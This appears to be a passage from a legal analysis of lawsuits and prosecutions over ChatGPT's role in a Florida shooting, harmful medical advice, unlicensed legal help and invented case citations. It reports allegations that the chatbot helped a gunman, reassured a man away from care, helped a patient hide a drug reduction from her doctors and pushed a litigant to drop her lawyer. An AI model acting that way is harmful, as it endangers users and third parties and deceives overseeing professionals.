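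Joshi's complaint instead alleges that ChatGPT created a "zone of danger". This echoes *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that people whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care to reduce it. The psychiatrist gave his patient nothing useful for the killing, whereas the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave the gunman useful information.

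She also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the whole public by promising to benefit "all of humanity". That seems too broad, because a mission statement doesn't specify a service the company has undertaken to perform, and by the same reasoning a charity with a similar slogan would owe everyone a duty of care. OpenAI's published promise to review threats is more specific, so it would be a better basis for the argument if it was in force at the time.

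#### Facts, products and free speech

In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, had already told reporters that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". If the same facts were easy to find online, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. Mall's allegation that the gunman could not have carried it out without ChatGPT looks very hard to prove. Causation is easier to argue if a human reviewer would have read the conversations and called the police in time, because the availability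 of the facts elsewhere would not necessarily have prevented that.

The accuracy of the answers matters less in deciding whether it was careless to give them. The chatbot's reply to the nephew was accurate too, but it would still have been careless to give it after he had written that he wanted his uncle dead.

To decide whether ChatGPT is a product, it helps to ask what change the plaintiff wants, as with the child's wrong dose. Joshi's proposed alternatives include software that recognises signs of risk across a conversation and sends serious cases to a person. That would change how the system works without suppressing any opinion. A demand that ChatGPT never discuss past shootings would be much closer to an objection to content, and would also stop students and journalists from using ChatGPT to learn about them.

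OpenAI also raised a First Amendment defence. Joshi responds that free speech does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Decisions about testing, monitoring and review are easy to classify as conduct, but the answers themselves are harder to classify that way because the gunman received only words from OpenAI.

*Rice* is of limited help to her because she has no admission of intent like Paladin's. *Braun* is more useful because it allows a negligence claim when the danger is apparent from the text itself. She would argue that the conversations, read together, were as alarming as the "gun for hire" advertisement. OpenAI would respond that an editor approves each advertisement before printing it, while nobody approves a chatbot's replies. No ruling on OpenAI's motions appears to have been reported by early December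 2026.

### What a Florida prosecutor would have to prove

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a general investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026 (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). On April 21 he also opened a criminal investigation. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) says he was considering whether the corporation itself could be criminally liable.

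*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), an announcement from Uthmeier's office, quotes him as saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." The announcement relies on a Florida law that makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who commits it.

The comparison leaves out the accomplice's state of mind. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, an accomplice must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have done or said something intended to help bring it about. A librarian who answered the gunman's questions over several months without guessing his purpose would not face a murder charge, even if her answers helped him.

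| Whose state of mind | What the prosecutor might show | Enough for aiding murder? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It produced useful answers | No, since it is not a legal person and cannot be charged |
| A tester | She knew the model sometimes helped people who described violent plans | No, because this is knowledge of a general risk |
| An executive | He approved weak safeguards in order to gain users | No, although it may be reckless |
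| A reviewer | He read the gunman's messages, understood them and did nothing | Probably not, unless he wanted the attack to happen |
| The company | Its employees together knew all the relevant facts | Not without a person whose intent the court can attribute to it |

The reviewer is the hardest of these cases. He would have known about the crime, and *Lauria* suggests that knowledge can sometimes be enough when the crime is very serious. But Florida's instruction requires intent, and the reviewer would only have failed to act, which is rarely a crime without a legal duty to act. Combining his knowledge with the executive's decision would not establish the company's intent because, as the court explained in *Southland*, that intent has to come from a person who had it.

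The prosecutors subpoenaed policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on threats of violence, threats of self-harm and cooperation with the police. They also requested organisation charts from three dates and a list of ChatGPT's employees. These records could show who was responsible for safety and whether the rules changed. The published list of requested records does not include any showing who, if anyone, read the gunman's conversations, which would be the most important fact for a charge of aiding.

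Manslaughter might be a more realistic charge, since Florida's statute includes killings by "culpable negligence", roughly a reckless disregard for human life. The prosecutor could then rely on what executives knew about the general danger. He would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that their conduct caused the deaths, even though another person deliberately fired the gun.

Section 230 could matter more here than in a federal prosecution, because it exempts federal criminal law but overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones. OpenAI could therefore raise it against Florida, although it would face the same difficulty that ChatGPT wrote the answers. In September, Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI abets crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

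### Florida's civil suit

The state has an easier task in its civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed on June 1, 2026. It alleges in the complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted", but it does not have to prove that OpenAI was an accomplice. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the ten counts. The state wants damages, an order to hand over profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation.

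The deceptive practices claim avoids most of the problems with intent, because a business can break Florida's consumer law without meaning to mislead anyone. The penalties require a "willful" violation, but the statute defines that to include cases where a business should have known its conduct was deceptive, which most lawyers would call negligence.

This claim also avoids much of the free speech argument, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The state objects to what OpenAI told customers about ChatGPT, including advertisements that promoted it for managing their health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. This part of the complaint might be more useful to the man who had the stroke than the parts about the shooting.

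The complaint accuses Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct" and alleges that he chose which features went into production. If the state can prove this, it will have a named individual whose state of mind a court can examine, which the criminal case seems to lack. But recklessness would not make Altman an accomplice to murder.

The case was in federal court for part of the summer. On September 10, Mealey's (2026) reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* that a federal judge had sent it back because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims. Later that month, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopted more safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026) in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. He filed the request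 in the June case, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. No decision on it appears to have been reported by early December.

To get a temporary injunction, the state does not have to prove a guilty mind, but it must generally show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. The state may find the last point difficult to show, because a halt to new models does not remove the old ones. On the child-safety benchmark that Hilbert cites, OpenAI's later models did far better than GPT-4o, so a halt after GPT-4o would have left users with the less safe system. The state can reply that GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, so a newer model can also be less safe. An order requiring each new OpenAI model to pass specific tests before release would address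 that danger more directly than a ban on development.

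## Professional malpractice and practice without a licence

Suppose a dentist had told the man to stop his blood thinner. The man's lawyer would sue for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. She would have to show what a competent dentist would have said, not how a reasonable company tests its software.

A malpractice claim normally requires a professional relationship. A dentist owes professional care to a patient he has agreed to treat, but not to a stranger who overhears him at a party. Courts occasionally relax this requirement. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a hospital doctor told a nurse practitioner by telephone that her patient did not need a hospital bed, and the patient died of sepsis. Minnesota's Supreme Court let the family sue the doctor, although he had never met the patient, because he could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his answer.

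A professional must use the skill and care of a competent member of the profession. The standard does not require exceptional skill, and a professional can make a mistake without being negligent. Jurors rarely know what a competent dentist asks before an extraction, so the patient usually needs an expert from the same field to explain it. The patient does not need an expert if the mistake is obvious to anybody, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The rules on causation and damage are the same as in any negligence case.

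### Computer malpractice

In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company had bought a business computer that did little of what the seller had promised, and it sued partly for "computer malpractice". A federal judge in New Jersey declined to create that tort. He did not think that work should attract greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business. (The buyer won anyway, for breach of warranty.)

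Most later courts have also refused to hold programmers to a professional malpractice standard, because programming lacks the usual marks of a profession. New York's highest court listed those marks in *Chase Scientific Research v. NIA Group* (2001), a case about insurance brokers: long formal training, a licence, a code of conduct stricter than the market's, and a system for disciplining members who break it. Programmers generally have none of these, since anyone may write software and no board can bar a programmer from working.

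Judges have been more willing to apply a professional standard when the defendant sold advice about computers. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, which had helped a client choose an unsuitable system. The client had paid for the firm's judgment, and accountants' written standards covered that kind of work.

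A chatbot that questions a patient looks more like the consultant than the business computer. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes a user asking ChatGPT about a test result. The chatbot asked whether the result was his own, whether he had taken the test recently, and whether he wanted help with a treatment plan. A doctor might ask similar questions, but no doctor at OpenAI had agreed to treat him. *Warren* suggests that foreseeable reliance could substitute for such an agreement, although the defendant in that case was a licensed doctor.

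Plaintiffs also have a practical reason to avoid the word "malpractice". California limits compensation for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases. In 2026 the limit is $470,000 if the patient survives. It applies only to licensed providers, so an injured person may be able to claim more from an AI company than from a doctor who made the same mistake.

### Permission to give advice

Arguments about chatbots and professions often confuse malpractice with practice without a licence. Licensing law can prohibit an unlicensed person from giving even perfect advice, but it does not necessarily prohibit dreadful advice from a licensed doctor.

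| Question | What mainly decides it | What usually doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| May the system give this advice at all? | Licensing laws | Whether the advice was good |
| How good must the advice be? | The standard of care, or the test for a defect | Whether anybody held a licence |
| Who is responsible when a licensed professional relies on it? | The professional's own duties, plus any claim against the developer | Which tool the professional used |

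Lawyers have litigated for decades over whether legal software amounts to practising law without a licence. New York's highest court held in 1967 that *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, was not the practice of law, because the author had addressed the general public and advised nobody in particular. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that prepared documents from the user's answers, was the practice of law. Within months the state legislature exempted such software, provided that it carried a clear notice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the operator of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence. The site had asked customers questions and chosen their legal exemptions for them, and the court did not think automation made any difference.

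These cases depend largely on whether the user received advice about his own situation. A chatbot that tells a particular man to stop taking his blood thinner is much closer to the bankruptcy website than to the book.

Medical licensing laws can be extremely broad. The law firm Cooley (2026) quotes Pennsylvania's definition of medicine, which includes the art and science of preserving health. Read literally, that would cover telling a relative to go to bed early. California forbids anyone without a certificate to diagnose or treat, but it lets unlicensed practitioners offer some health services if they disclose in writing that they are not licensed physicians. This exception does not protect anyone who recommends stopping a prescribed drug, so it would not cover the reply about the blood thinner.

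A chatbot cannot get a medical licence by passing the medical exams, because California licenses only humans to practise medicine. If a court decided that a chatbot practises medicine, the ruling would cover its good answers as well as its bad ones.

### The medical suits of 2026

#### The pastor with blood clots

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law alleges in the complaint that he started with impersonal questions about his digestive problems, and that ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider when he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024. It alleges that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate blood pressure and other automatic functions. ChatGPT allegedly recommended resting in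 a recliner and told him that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more.

On July 13, 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. Hours earlier, he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had called this "not something dangerous". It had also drawn on his faith to reassure him.

The complaint contains two accounts of causation that need different evidence. The first is that the advice to keep still helped cause the clots, which the plaintiff's doctors thought likely. The second is that the clots were already forming and the chatbot's reassurance delayed treatment. To prove the second, he would have to show that a doctor would have found the clots in time if he had gone sooner. Either way, he needs medical experts, as he would in a malpractice case.

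He has not brought a malpractice claim. One of his lawyers, Matthew Bergman, said in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT would be guilty of malpractice if it were a physician. The complaint makes a more cautious comparison in its claim for negligent failure to warn, measuring OpenAI against a "reasonably prudent technology company". Such a company might test its software thoroughly but not know how to examine a swollen leg.

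OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. This does not settle the licensing question, because somebody who denies being a doctor and then diagnoses an illness may still be practising medicine. OpenAI also said it is too simple to attribute people's medical decisions entirely to chatbots, an argument that may help it on causation. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the case has joined the coordinated ChatGPT suits in San Francisco.

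#### The engineer with epilepsy

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 27. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that they also allege the chatbot helped her hide the reduction from her doctors.

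This case resembles the blood-thinner case more than the other real cases do. The alleged secrecy makes carelessness easier to prove, because jurors hardly need an expert to know that a competent professional does not help a patient hide such a change. The secrecy also matters for causation, since a doctor who knew about the plan could have stopped it.

The link to her death is harder to prove. Colliander, relying on the family's lawyers, reports that the medical examiner found the cause to be sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. This can also kill people who are taking their medicine, although poorly controlled seizures raise the risk. The parents would need evidence that she would probably have survived that period on her usual treatment. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested this claim, and no ruling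 appears to have been reported by early December.

#### Mental health treatment

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a man's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that a crisis followed.

It is harder to say where treatment begins in such a case. A schedule for reducing a drug is plainly medical, but therapists, friends and self-help books all encourage people to see their problems differently. Winters's lawyers, who also accuse OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence, point to open-ended questions and "clinical empathy", but people who aren't therapists use both too. California's statute defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship", so the man may have to prove the kind of relationship that a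 malpractice claim requires.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) could also hurt his case. The California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering free help. An AI company will compare its chatbot with the pastors. But the pastors counselled one man they knew, while the company offers counselling to millions of strangers and can change how the chatbot responds to all of them.

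A fourth suit, over a student's fatal overdose, uses the same licensing theory. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes OpenAI's reply that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Withdrawing that version protects later users but is no defence to a claim about what the student read.

### What a licensing violation proves

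Winters uses the licensing laws to argue for negligence per se. If he succeeds, the court will presume that OpenAI was careless, and he will not need a document like the tester's report to prove a breach.

In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence. The licensing law existed to protect patients from unskilled treatment, so she had to show that his treatment had been unskilled. The state legislature later changed the rule, and unlicensed medical practice that causes an injury now counts as evidence of negligence.

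California's requirement that the violation caused the injury leads to a similar problem. If ChatGPT had told Winters exactly what a good doctor would have, OpenAI's lack of a licence would have made no difference to his health. To connect the violation with his injury, he will probably have to show that the advice was worse than a competent doctor's, which is most of what he would have to show in a malpractice claim.

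The other statute he relies on, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, is a poor fit for the facts. It took effect on January 1, 2026, almost six months after he fell ill, and it forbids AI systems to use words that imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. Tech Justice Law argues that the chatbot's authoritative tone implied a licence, but many unlicensed people also sound authoritative. Pennsylvania alleges a clearer violation in its suit against Character.AI, where, according to ArentFox Schiff, it claims that a chatbot invented a licence number.

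Breaking a licensing law does not show that anyone knew the advice was dangerous, so punitive damages would need separate evidence. A violation is more useful as grounds for a court order. Winters wants OpenAI to make its chatbot refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to suspend its health service, ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors approve it. The first order would have stopped the chatbot from reassuring him. It would also stop the chatbot from telling the man in the blood-thinner case to keep taking his pills.

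### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Licensing laws also protect other professions. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. The fullest account cited here is *Algorithmic Backfire*, from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. Google's Gemini model wrote it from news coverage, so some details may be unreliable.

According to that account, a woman settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and later showed ChatGPT her lawyer's emails. Nippon Life alleges that the chatbot endorsed her doubts about his advice, encouraged her to dismiss him and helped her try to reopen the case. A judge refused to reopen it in February 2025, but the chatbot allegedly went on to draft dozens of pointless motions, each of which cost the insurer money. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive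 damages. The punitive damages would be 33 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will be constitutional.

Ho (2026), in a blog post supporting the suit, quotes OpenAI's response that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

The insurer could not sue for malpractice, because a lawyer owes professional care to his client and generally not to the other side. The licensing theory avoids that problem, but laws against unlicensed legal practice mainly protect people who receive bad legal advice, and here that was the woman. If ChatGPT talked her out of sound advice and into hopeless motions, she has a more natural claim than the insurer. She was also entitled to represent herself, and a court can punish a litigant directly for abusive filings.

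Ho prefers a theory from Stanford's CodeX centre called "architectural negligence", under which OpenAI is at fault for designing ChatGPT to sound authoritative. Because this claim is about design, nobody would have to decide what counts as practising law. The insurer would still have to explain why OpenAI owed a duty to its user's opponent.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

When a licensed professional uses a chatbot to give advice, practice without a licence is not an issue, because the professional is allowed to give that advice. Courts have had little trouble holding the professional responsible for it.

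In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, explain that the software was no excuse because a lawyer who signs a filing in federal court personally certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. He breaks that promise by failing to check, whether the false citation came from a chatbot, a textbook or a trainee. A lawyer in Massachusetts tried unsuccessfully to blame interns.

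The lawyer's state of mind still affects how serious the wrong is. Filing an invented case without checking it is a failure of competence and diligence, but defending it after learning that it may not exist is dishonesty towards the court. The judge in *Mata* punished the lawyers mainly for vouching for the cases after he had questioned them. The judge in *United States v. Cohen* did not find bad faith and imposed no sanctions.

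Unlike a sanction, which protects the court, a malpractice claim compensates the client, who must prove that the lawyer's mistake caused him a loss. The judge in *Mata* dismissed the passenger's suit because he had brought it too late. If no real authority could have saved the suit, the invented ones did him little financial harm. A client who lost a winnable case because his lawyer cited invented authorities would have a much stronger claim.

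Restrepo and colleagues also offer a theory of why models invent cases, and they think this theory makes the danger more foreseeable. They reduce a language model to one attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when the model predicts the next one. They represent each kind of text by a pair of numbers, (0.8, 0) for correct legal text and (0.9, 0.5) for invented text. At each step the model produces whichever kind scores highest against a running average of the conversation. In a simulated version of the *Mata* brief, it writes six correct pieces and then invents a case. They attribute the switch to the difficulty of the legal question.

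But the chosen numbers guarantee the switch. Once correct text dominates the average, more correct text scores about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and invented text scores about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the simplified model must start inventing, however easy the question was. It therefore can't show that real models fail this way. The practical warning is still sound, because a lawyer who checks the first few citations and finds them accurate has learned little about the last one. Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts did not need the theory to punish anyone.

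### Doctors when AI becomes normal practice

The same principle applies to a dentist who types the man's question into a chatbot and repeats the answer. If a competent dentist would have asked why the man took the drug, the dentist who relied on the chatbot is liable for not asking. ArentFox Schiff warns health providers that they risk negligence claims if they "rubber stamp" AI assessments without using their own judgment.

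The professional may try to pass some of the loss to the developer. The developer will answer that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. This argument is convincing when the professional could easily have seen the mistake, but much less so for the scan-reading tool the UK Taskforce discussed, because a radiologist would struggle to notice its errors.

The problem is harder if most dentists start to use AI. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand accepted that a whole industry could be careless, but courts usually give doctors more say over their own standard, treating what competent practitioners do as the main evidence of what the law requires. English law similarly protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, provided it stands up to logical analysis.

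As long as few dentists use a medication checker, one who ignores it is legally safe if he otherwise gives normal care, but one who abandons normal care on the software's recommendation takes a considerable legal risk. As more dentists adopt the checker, experts will for a time be able to honestly defend either choice. Eventually the patient's expert may testify that any competent dentist would have run the check, and a dentist who didn't will have to explain why.

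Courts occasionally require a precaution before the profession adopts it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye specialists had not tested a young woman for glaucoma, and she lost much of her sight. Specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 because the disease was so rare at that age. The Washington Supreme Court still found them negligent, since the test was cheap, harmless and reliable. A court might also require a ten-second AI check, but only if the check is reliable, because false alarms can lead a dentist to withhold drugs that patients need.

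The dentist would still have to use his own judgment if he used the checker. If it raises 100 warnings a year and 95 are wrong, he is not careless merely because he overrides most of them. But if he dismisses a warning about this man's blood thinner without reading it, the record of that warning will be strong evidence against him. Following a warning without checking it could also be careless, if a competent dentist would have noticed that it was about a different patient.

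### A professional standard for chatbots

The Next Web reports that Winters's lawyers want chatbots held to the standard of a licensed physician. Section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives this some support. It requires anyone who undertakes to provide a professional service to use the skill that members of the profession normally have, unless he represents that he has more or less. In *Brown*, the court held the unlicensed chiropractor to a professional standard of care because he had offered to treat the patient.

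A general chatbot belongs to no profession. The question about the blood thinner could have gone to a dentist, a pharmacist, a cardiologist or a nurse on a helpline. Winters's chatbot mixed medicine with religious encouragement, and a pastor who offered only the encouragement would not be held to a medical standard of care. The most sensible comparison is with whoever normally does the work that the answer replaced. A court would make that comparison separately for each answer, so the same chatbot could be compared to a pharmacist in one message and a tax adviser in the next.

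Choosing which profession's standard to apply to AI-generated advice would cause less trouble than it seems to, because a court does not have to choose when every plausible profession would have avoided the error. For example, a cardiologist and a nurse know different things about how long a patient can pause a blood thinner, but neither would tell a patient to stop without asking why he takes it.

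A more serious objection is that the standard would make companies pay for individual bad answers even if they had designed and tested the system well. Suppose that nurses on a helpline give 200 careless answers in every 10,000, and a chatbot gives 50 in every 10,000 that would be careless coming from a nurse. The chatbot company would be responsible for up to 50 injuries, and the nurses' employer for up to 200. The company with the safer service would pay less per question, so the standard would not punish it for replacing people.

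The total cost could still be enormous, because a chatbot answers far more questions than any helpline. Many of its users would otherwise have asked nobody. If the company responds by refusing medical questions, this will mostly hurt people who cannot reach a nurse. That is a reason to apply the standard first to services sold as health advisers, and more slowly to a general chatbot that gives a cautious answer when asked.

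Comparing a model with humans could also become too lenient. Under section 289 of the same *Restatement*, a person with superior knowledge or judgment must use it. If a model reliably recognises pituitary tumours from symptoms, including tumours that most general practitioners would miss, and the company switches that ability off to save money, the company should not escape liability by pointing out that a human would have missed the tumour too.

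Models do not outperform people at everything, so the standard of care would have to rise task by task. ArentFox Schiff cites a Mount Sinai evaluation in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That rate is alarming, but a court would also want to know how doctors or helpline nurses did with the same written cases.

The standard should also depend on when the advice was given. ArentFox Schiff reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a model with 71% fewer factual problems in its health answers. A jury should not judge what ChatGPT told Winters in July 2025 by a model released ten months later, just as it would not judge a surgeon by a technique nobody had yet invented. It could fairly ask what a well-designed system could have done at the time, with the competent human's advice as the minimum standard.

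Better machine performance could also change the standard for people. The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once computers are safer than people at a task and can practically replace them, courts should measure human defendants against the computer. His proposal goes further than *Helling*, which required eye specialists to use a simple test but not to match its accuracy without it. It is reasonable to expect a dentist to consult a better adviser when one is available, but not to have all of that adviser's knowledge.

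## Disclaimers, terms of use and the user's own fault

OpenAI answered Scott Winters's lawsuit partly by saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". The company tells users much the same in the terms they accept. A disclaimer like this can help a company in four ways, but wording that works for one may be useless for another.

A disclaimer can stop a duty of care from arising. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* won because it had given its reference "without responsibility". Disclaimers are most effective against claims for financial loss, where the duty depends on someone accepting responsibility for the advice. They work poorly when a company's conduct contradicts them, which is why Wong would not treat a one-sentence disclaimer as decisive.

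A disclaimer can also satisfy a duty to warn, but only if it reaches the user, identifies the danger and conveys how serious it is. Even an adequate warning may not excuse a design that the company could easily have made safer.

A waiver is a user's agreement not to sue, or to accept a limited sum. Because it is a contract, it generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The uncle whose nephew hid his pills had not agreed to a waiver, and neither had bystanders at Florida State University who had never used ChatGPT.

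Finally, a disclaimer can help show that the user was careless to rely on the advice. This argument does not require a contract, and it usually reduces the damages instead of ending the case.

| What the man with the stroke saw | Prevents a duty? | Adequate warning? | Waives liability? | Makes his reliance careless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on the screen | Unlikely | Too vague about the danger | No | Slightly |
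| Terms telling him not to rely on the output | Perhaps, for financial loss | Doubtful, since few people read terms | Only as far as the law allows | Slightly, if he never read them |
| "Stopping this drug can cause a stroke, so ask your doctor first" in the reply | No | Yes | No | Strongly, if he ignored it |

### The companies' terms and their advertising

In its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual customers in the United States, OpenAI tells users not to treat output "as a substitute for professional advice" and makes them accept that they use it at their "sole risk". It caps its total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If the man's stroke cost him $500,000, he could claim at most $100 as a free user, or $240 if he had paid $20 a month. He would also have to take his claim to a private arbitrator, without a jury, unless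 he had opted out within 30 days of opening his account.

A separate OpenAI policy from October 2025 forbids using the company's services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. But according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour, and ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. The policy makes sense for a clinic that passes the output on to patients, but little sense for a man who asks about his own pills, because the only tailored advice in that conversation comes from ChatGPT.

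In its 2023 terms for generative AI, Google told users not to rely on it for medical or legal advice. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy puts more of the burden on businesses by requiring them to have a qualified professional review such advice before their customers receive it.

OpenAI announced a health service in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), six days after its current terms took effect. It promised to help users feel "more informed, prepared, and confident". Users can connect their medical records, and MedCity News reports that they can receive daily guidance tailored to their diet, activity and health history. However, OpenAI says the service "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users’ Medical Data*. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI updated its announcement to say it was launching the service to American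 adults.

This advertising weakens the disclaimers. A man who has connected his medical records could reasonably expect the chatbot to take into account why he takes a blood thinner. If it tells him to stop taking it anyway, a general statement that it does not offer treatment will seem to contradict what the company advertised.

### Legal limits on waivers

OpenAI chose California law for its American terms. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for his own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this also prevents a company from capping the damages for a wilful injury. The same court decided in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a waiver cannot cover gross negligence. A company also cannot use its terms to escape strict liability when a defective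 product injures a consumer, so the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product matters here too.

Whether a company can disclaim ordinary negligence depends partly on how much people need its service. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital required a patient to sign away his right to sue before admitting him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver because the public needs hospitals and patients cannot bargain with them. California courts enforce waivers for gyms and other recreation. An AI company will argue that nobody has to use a chatbot, which is convincing when the user wants help with a poem. A service that holds a patient's medical records and answers his questions when his dentist is closed is more like the hospital.

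The rule is simpler in the United Kingdom, where section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars a business from excluding or limiting its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The section covers notices as well as contracts, and a consumer does not accept the risk merely by knowing about such a notice. A waiver of liability for financial loss, such as the woman's $9,000 tax penalty, must be fair.

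English law also limits attempts to present a waiver as a denial of duty. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor carelessly valued a modest house for a lender. He knew that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation, but had disclaimed responsibility to her. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer had to pass the statutory test of reasonableness, and that it failed. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* did not face this test because Parliament only introduced it in 1977.

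The EU's revised Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a court accepts that a chatbot is defective because it didn't ask a question it should have asked, the company could not avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong.

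| Claim by the man with the stroke | California | United Kingdom | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A waiver might work, unless *Tunkl* applies | A waiver does not work | Not covered, so national law decides |
| Gross negligence or wilful injury | A waiver does not work | A waiver does not work | Not covered, so national law decides |
| Defective product | A waiver does not work | A waiver does not work | A waiver does not work |

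OpenAI acknowledges these differences with separate terms for Europe and American terms that limit liability only as far as the law permits. A user who reads about the $100 cap may still give up on a good claim, because he cannot tell from the contract how far a court would enforce the cap.

A contract the user accepted can affect a claim by relatives over the user's death. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California appeal court held that a waiver signed by a young man before a fatal diving lesson also defeated his family's claim. Adam Raine's parents can respond that California generally lets a minor cancel a contract and lets his heirs do so if he dies. That would weaken any argument based on the terms as a contract, but OpenAI could still argue that ignoring its warnings was careless.

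A company can also use its terms to pass on the cost of a claim by someone who never agreed to them. OpenAI requires businesses that use its services under these terms to reimburse it for such claims, where the law allows. Suppose the dentist's practice used an ordinary ChatGPT account to answer the man's question. He could sue OpenAI without being bound by the cap, but OpenAI could seek reimbursement from the practice.

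### *Walters v. OpenAI*

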